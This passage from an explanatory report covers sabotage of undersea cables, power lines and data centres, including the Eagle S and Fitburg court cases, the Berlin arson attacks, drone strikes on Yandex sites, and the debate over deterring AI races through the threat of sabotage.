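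The court dismissed the case in October 2025 without deciding whether the officers were guilty. Under the law of the sea, only the ship's flag state or the sailors' home countries may prosecute after an "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. The judges ruled that the loss of the anchor was such an incident, so Finland could not prosecute the officers. They also found that the damage fell short of the most serious charge, partly because Finland had enough spare capacity to reroute power and data.

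On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned most of that decision, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed* (2026). The judges accepted that the anchor's fall could count as an accident but rejected that explanation for the dragging after the radio call, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. They sent the case back to the district court. LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026) reports that the officers and the shipping company have asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. It also puts the extra cost to the police at about €1.39 million, mostly for overtime at Christmas, although its headline says nearly €14 million.

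The owners of EstLink 2 want about €105 million from the three officers, who have left the country. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes their prosecution as unlikely, because they would probably not agree to return.

The Fitburg case went much further. The cargo ship was sailing from St Petersburg to Israel on 31 December 2025 when it dragged its anchor chain for about 130 kilometres, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months.

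According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the anchor's lock worked, the anchor had been up when the ship left port, and the drag mark ran back to the edge of Russian waters. The judges concluded that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left those waters. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain gave the order or that the bosun helped lower it. The judges held that both must have known, and that the bosun helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. They also found that the purpose was to do as much harm to society as possible.

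*Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that the captain and crew member must together pay about €1.9 million in damages. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal. According to the report, the court held nobody above the captain responsible. The Kremlin may have ordered the act, or somebody aboard may have acted for their own reasons.

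The cases differ largely because of the condition of the equipment. The Eagle S had worn-out gear, which offered an innocent explanation, but the Fitburg's lock worked, so that explanation was not available. Similarly, a saboteur is safer at a badly maintained data centre because a failure there has many other possible causes, which an innocent technician can also point to.

### How much a single clue can prove

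Some illustrative numbers show why the starting point matters so much. Suppose an investigator begins by thinking that one anchor drop in ten is deliberate, and that a working lock turns up in 90% of deliberate drops and 5% of accidental ones. Finding a working lock multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18:

(1 ÷ 9) × 18 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1

Odds of 2 to 1 that the act was deliberate equal a probability of 67%. If the crew also drags the anchor for hours without stopping, and this is four times as common in deliberate cases as in accidental ones, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. This calculation assumes the two clues are independent.

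Suppose that only one in 1,000 hardware failures at an AI site is deliberate. Evidence that would nearly convince an operator of sabotage at sea would multiply the odds of 1 to 999 by 72, so the probability of sabotage is only about 7%. The operator would still be right to suspect a faulty part.

It is disputed whether the cable breaks were deliberate and whether a state ordered them. Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas have told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The later Fitburg verdict weakens the claim that all the breaks were accidents, but a crew dragging its anchor on purpose doesn't prove that a government told it to.

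### The arson attacks on Berlin's power lines

People have claimed responsibility for an arson attack in Berlin, but police still cannot say with certainty who they are. Early on 9 September 2025, arsonists burned high-voltage cables in the south-east of the city, cutting power to about 50,000 households, some for up to 60 hours. An anonymous letter described the fire as an attack on the Adlershof technology park. The news agency dpa's summary in *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* lists the firms and institutes named in the letter by field (IT, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology, space, security and arms) and does not mention AI.

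The next attack did involve AI, at least as a motive. On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed cables near the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power in freezing weather, and full recovery took around 100 hours, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Massive Ausfälle* (2026). A letter signed by the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a left-wing extremist name in use since 2011, blamed the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The letter also called on others to sabotage data centres, the chip industry and its suppliers.

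Most of the people who lost power were residents, and the letter included an apology to the poorer ones. A data centre on the same cables would also have lost its supply, but the letter contains no claim that one was the target. The attack shows that hostility to AI can be one motive for cutting a city's power, but an AI operator can't tell from it whether its own site is in danger.

Anyone can claim responsibility for an attack, so investigators look for details that only the arsonists could know. Berlin's police consider the January letter authentic, according to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag. Others still dispute who was behind it. People claiming to belong to the original group of 2011 published a letter disowning the attack, and nobody can verify their identity either. Some commentators suspected a foreign state of staging the attack under a false name, but those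 who claimed the attack rejected this as speculation, according to Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026). Their denial is weak evidence, since both a real group and an impostor would make it.

Accounts also differ on how the arsonists chose the spot. Berlin's energy senator thought they had probably used public data, but according to the letter the cables were "not publicly documented". If the letter is right, far fewer people could have known where they were, though arsonists have a reason to exaggerate how well informed they are.

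The investigation has been slow. Rommel said in June that the perpetrators worked secretly and left few traces. A reward of one million euros had brought in at least 100 tips but apparently no strong lead. Prosecutors could not yet say whether the Volcano Group was one fixed group or a name that different people adopted for single attacks. If different people used the name, investigators could solve one fire and learn nothing about the others.

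In July the *Berliner Kurier* announced a breakthrough and linked it to the January blackout (Mandurino, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, 2026). The suspects in the article seem to be the four people accused of the September 2025 attack. In March, police searched 17 flats and other premises in four towns and seized phones and other devices. The suspects are challenging the seizure in court. If they succeed, police will have to return the devices and may be unable to use what is on them, according to finanzen.at's *Anschlag in Berliner Südosten* (2026). A year after the fire, no court had ruled on the challenge.

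### What was the target at Sasovo?

Reports blame Ukrainian drones for the fire at Yandex's Sasovo site in October, but the intended target is less clear. The data centre is on the grounds of the Sasta plant, which makes precision machine tools that it says Russian defence companies use. The plant has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether the drones were aimed at the data centre, the plant or both. When the article appeared, neither Ukraine's military nor the regional authorities had confirmed a strike, and Yandex had acknowledged only an incident and power problems.

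Drones then hit two more Yandex data centres within three days, which makes it less likely that the damage at Sasovo was incidental, though the planners may also have wanted to hit the plant. The intended target matters legally because the laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives and require the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians. It also matters to other operators, because any large data centre within range should prepare if the drones were aimed at computers, while the main lesson is not to build next to an arms supplier if they were aimed at machine tools.

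### A cheap attack that nobody outside can check

Drones leave wreckage, so someone who wanted to delay a rival's AI project quietly would choose a method that resembles an ordinary failure. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. The report claims that one kind of attack costing as little as $20,000 could take a $2 billion data centre offline for six months to a year.

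The public version leaves out the method, which is reasonable because a working recipe would help attackers, but nobody outside a small group can check the price or whether the attack would work. The claimed duration is at least plausible, because it depends on how long replacement parts take to arrive. A ship's anchor put EstLink 2 out of service for about six months, but Metcalf had 17 damaged transformers and was back in service after 27 days.

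Edouard and Jeremie Harris visited a data centre with former American special forces and interviewed officials and operators for their report. They say they learned of an attack that, had it succeeded, would have shut down a leading American technology company's data centre for months. They name no company, date or component. A reader cannot tell whether the operator proved sabotage or only suspected it, and making that distinction is the main difficulty in such cases.

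The report also warns of a quieter method, which is to delay supplies. China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres need, and the report expects delivery times to "lengthen mysteriously" if China thinks the United States is close to a breakthrough. These parts already have long waiting lists, so a supplier that delivered three months late because the government told it to would look much like one with too many customers.

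### Can the threat of sabotage deter a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that this vulnerability could deter states from racing for lasting dominance through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with bombing the data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

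The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on attribution. A missile's launch point is hard to hide, and the victim knows that it has been attacked. A developer whose training run keeps failing may blame its chips, and then the sabotage does not deter it from racing. A saboteur who wants the act to be understood as a warning has to claim it, which tells the victim whom to retaliate against. Staying hidden is safer but sends a weaker warning. Secrecy also lets a third country wreck a project and leave the obvious rival to take the blame.

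The other difficulty is detection, because a state that doesn't know how far its rival has got may strike too early or too late. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) concludes that the arrangement is stable only if states can see clearly into each other's projects and can reach them. It also concludes that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. A site that met the draft SL5 standard would be too well protected for rival states to do so.

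Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate part of this criticism. They argue that states already spy on one another's AI companies and that projects of this size are hard to hide. They recommend that governments announce which steps would provoke which response, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to get better at disabling a threatening project by cyberattack.

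These measures would make a rival's progress easier to detect, but they do less about unclaimed sabotage. The best defence of the proposal is probably that sabotage slows a project even if the victim never learns who did it, though this relies on repeated success rather than deterrence. A developer who suspects interference is likely to tighten security, which makes the project harder to sabotage again and harder to monitor. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. They favour an international ability to halt AI development instead, and want the sabotage scenario studied further.

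CSIS proposes a more conventional kind of deterrence, in which the United States would treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, leave open which companies qualify, and answer the first test with decisive force. This would suit a case like the Gulf, where Iran's drones hit Amazon's buildings and, on 11 March, an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites as targets. It would be harder to apply after an unexplained transformer failure, when the government would have no such list and investigators would need time to examine parts that the operator wanted to replace the same day.
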